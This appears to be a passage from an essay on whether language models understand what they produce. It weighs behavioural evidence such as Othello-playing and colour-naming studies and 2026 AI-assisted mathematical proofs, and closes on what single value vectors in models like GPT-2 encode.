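Good performance alone does not show how a system achieved it. Yetman imagines that Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she fails, she may still have had a good map and found the roads closed.

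Behaviour can make some explanations very implausible, though. A system that only looked up stored answers would fail on questions unlike any it had stored, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12. Researchers retrained the Othello model without a quarter of the possible games, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when they tested it on all kinds of games. In another study that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when the researchers rotated the codes, which broke the familiar pairings but preserved the relations between colours, and 13% when they shuffled the codes randomly.

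Mathematical results from 2026 are much stronger evidence of this kind. In "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

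These results are strong evidence against the view that a language model as a whole only repeats surface patterns of words. No earlier text contained the proofs, and familiar-looking phrases strung together would not pass a check of every step. Trying every possibility, like Maha on the roads, is not a promising explanation either. When an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

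The proofs also bear on a limit that Beckmann and Queloz described. They distinguished principles a model learns in training from principles it works out when it meets a new problem, and thought models had more trouble working out new ones. A proof of a long-open conjecture suggests that current systems can do a good deal of this, though Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) that Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way.

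The proof assistant Lean checks whether each line of a proof follows from others by fixed rules, without connecting any symbol to an object. A correct proof is therefore good evidence that mathematical terms have the right conceptual role in the system that found it, but little evidence about whether the system's word "coffee" refers to coffee.

A proof written by Claude tells us little about what a single value vector encodes. Claude is far more capable than GPT-2, but it has different weights and much more training, and GPT-2's drinks vector has not changed since 2019. Even within Claude, writing a proof depends on attention, feed-forward layers and the text already written working together, and each value vector might still only promote a group of related tokens. Similarly, the modular addition network computes sums correctly even though no single neuron in it adds two numbers.
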